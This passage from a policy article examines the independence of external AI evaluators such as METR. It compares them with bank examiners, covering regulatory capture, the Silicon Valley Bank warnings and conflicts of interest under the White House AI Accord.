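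The US government's current plans do not go this far. AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors could start work before they know what standards to apply.

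If each company hires its own auditor, the Accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Accord may also change little at companies that already have evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its embedded assessments meet its commitments under the Accord, and he finds that plausible.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside the employees. Karpf objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of severe fines. METR can't demand documents from a company, order it to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives, all of which US bank regulators can do to banks.

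Bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, but a bank takes them seriously because the regulator can punish it. An AI evaluator can't punish a company and depends on publicity, so redactions weaken it more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

Legal powers have not always made examiners effective. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, wrote a confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* for the New York Fed about what its supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. Beim found that they deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. Some of the people he interviewed called this capture, meaning that supervisors had come to serve the banks' interests. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues and said that the Fed fired her in 2012 because she refused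 to change a critical finding. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Examiners may also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they had found.

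Better evidence comes from American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seemed more lenient partly because they gave more weight to the local economy. An evaluator's verdict can therefore depend on who the evaluator works for, which is a reason for AI companies to alternate between evaluators with different backers.

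Karpf is also worried about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects that an evaluator who does the same work for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. That is somewhat reassuring, though the pay gap may be larger in AI. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which should help if the periods are long enough.

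Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts Andersen approved. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Andersen earned large fees from Enron, while METR and Transluce take no money from the companies for this work. But Karpf is right about enforcement, since Anthropic currently has no legal duty to agree if METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use. Amodei seems to accept part of the objection, because the legislation he proposed in November includes principles on both auditing and embedded evaluators.

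### Evaluators have audiences too

Evaluators also depend on people outside the companies. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. People who fund research on dangerous AI are probably more interested in hearing about danger than in hearing that all is well. Politicians also listen to METR, whose president told a Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents at a hearing titled "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

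Friendships and past work with company employees may have the opposite effect. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standards of independence for accountants. An evaluator with friends at a company may be much more willing to criticise a report's reasoning than to call the people who wrote it reckless.

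The influences of donors and friends could cancel out, but no outsider could verify that they had. A more practical safeguard would be for evaluators to study the raw evidence and record their own probability of catastrophe before they learn the company's conclusion. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR instead starts from the company's conclusion and considers whether to agree with it. This encourages evaluators to stay close to the company's rating, much as economists stay close to one another's forecasts.
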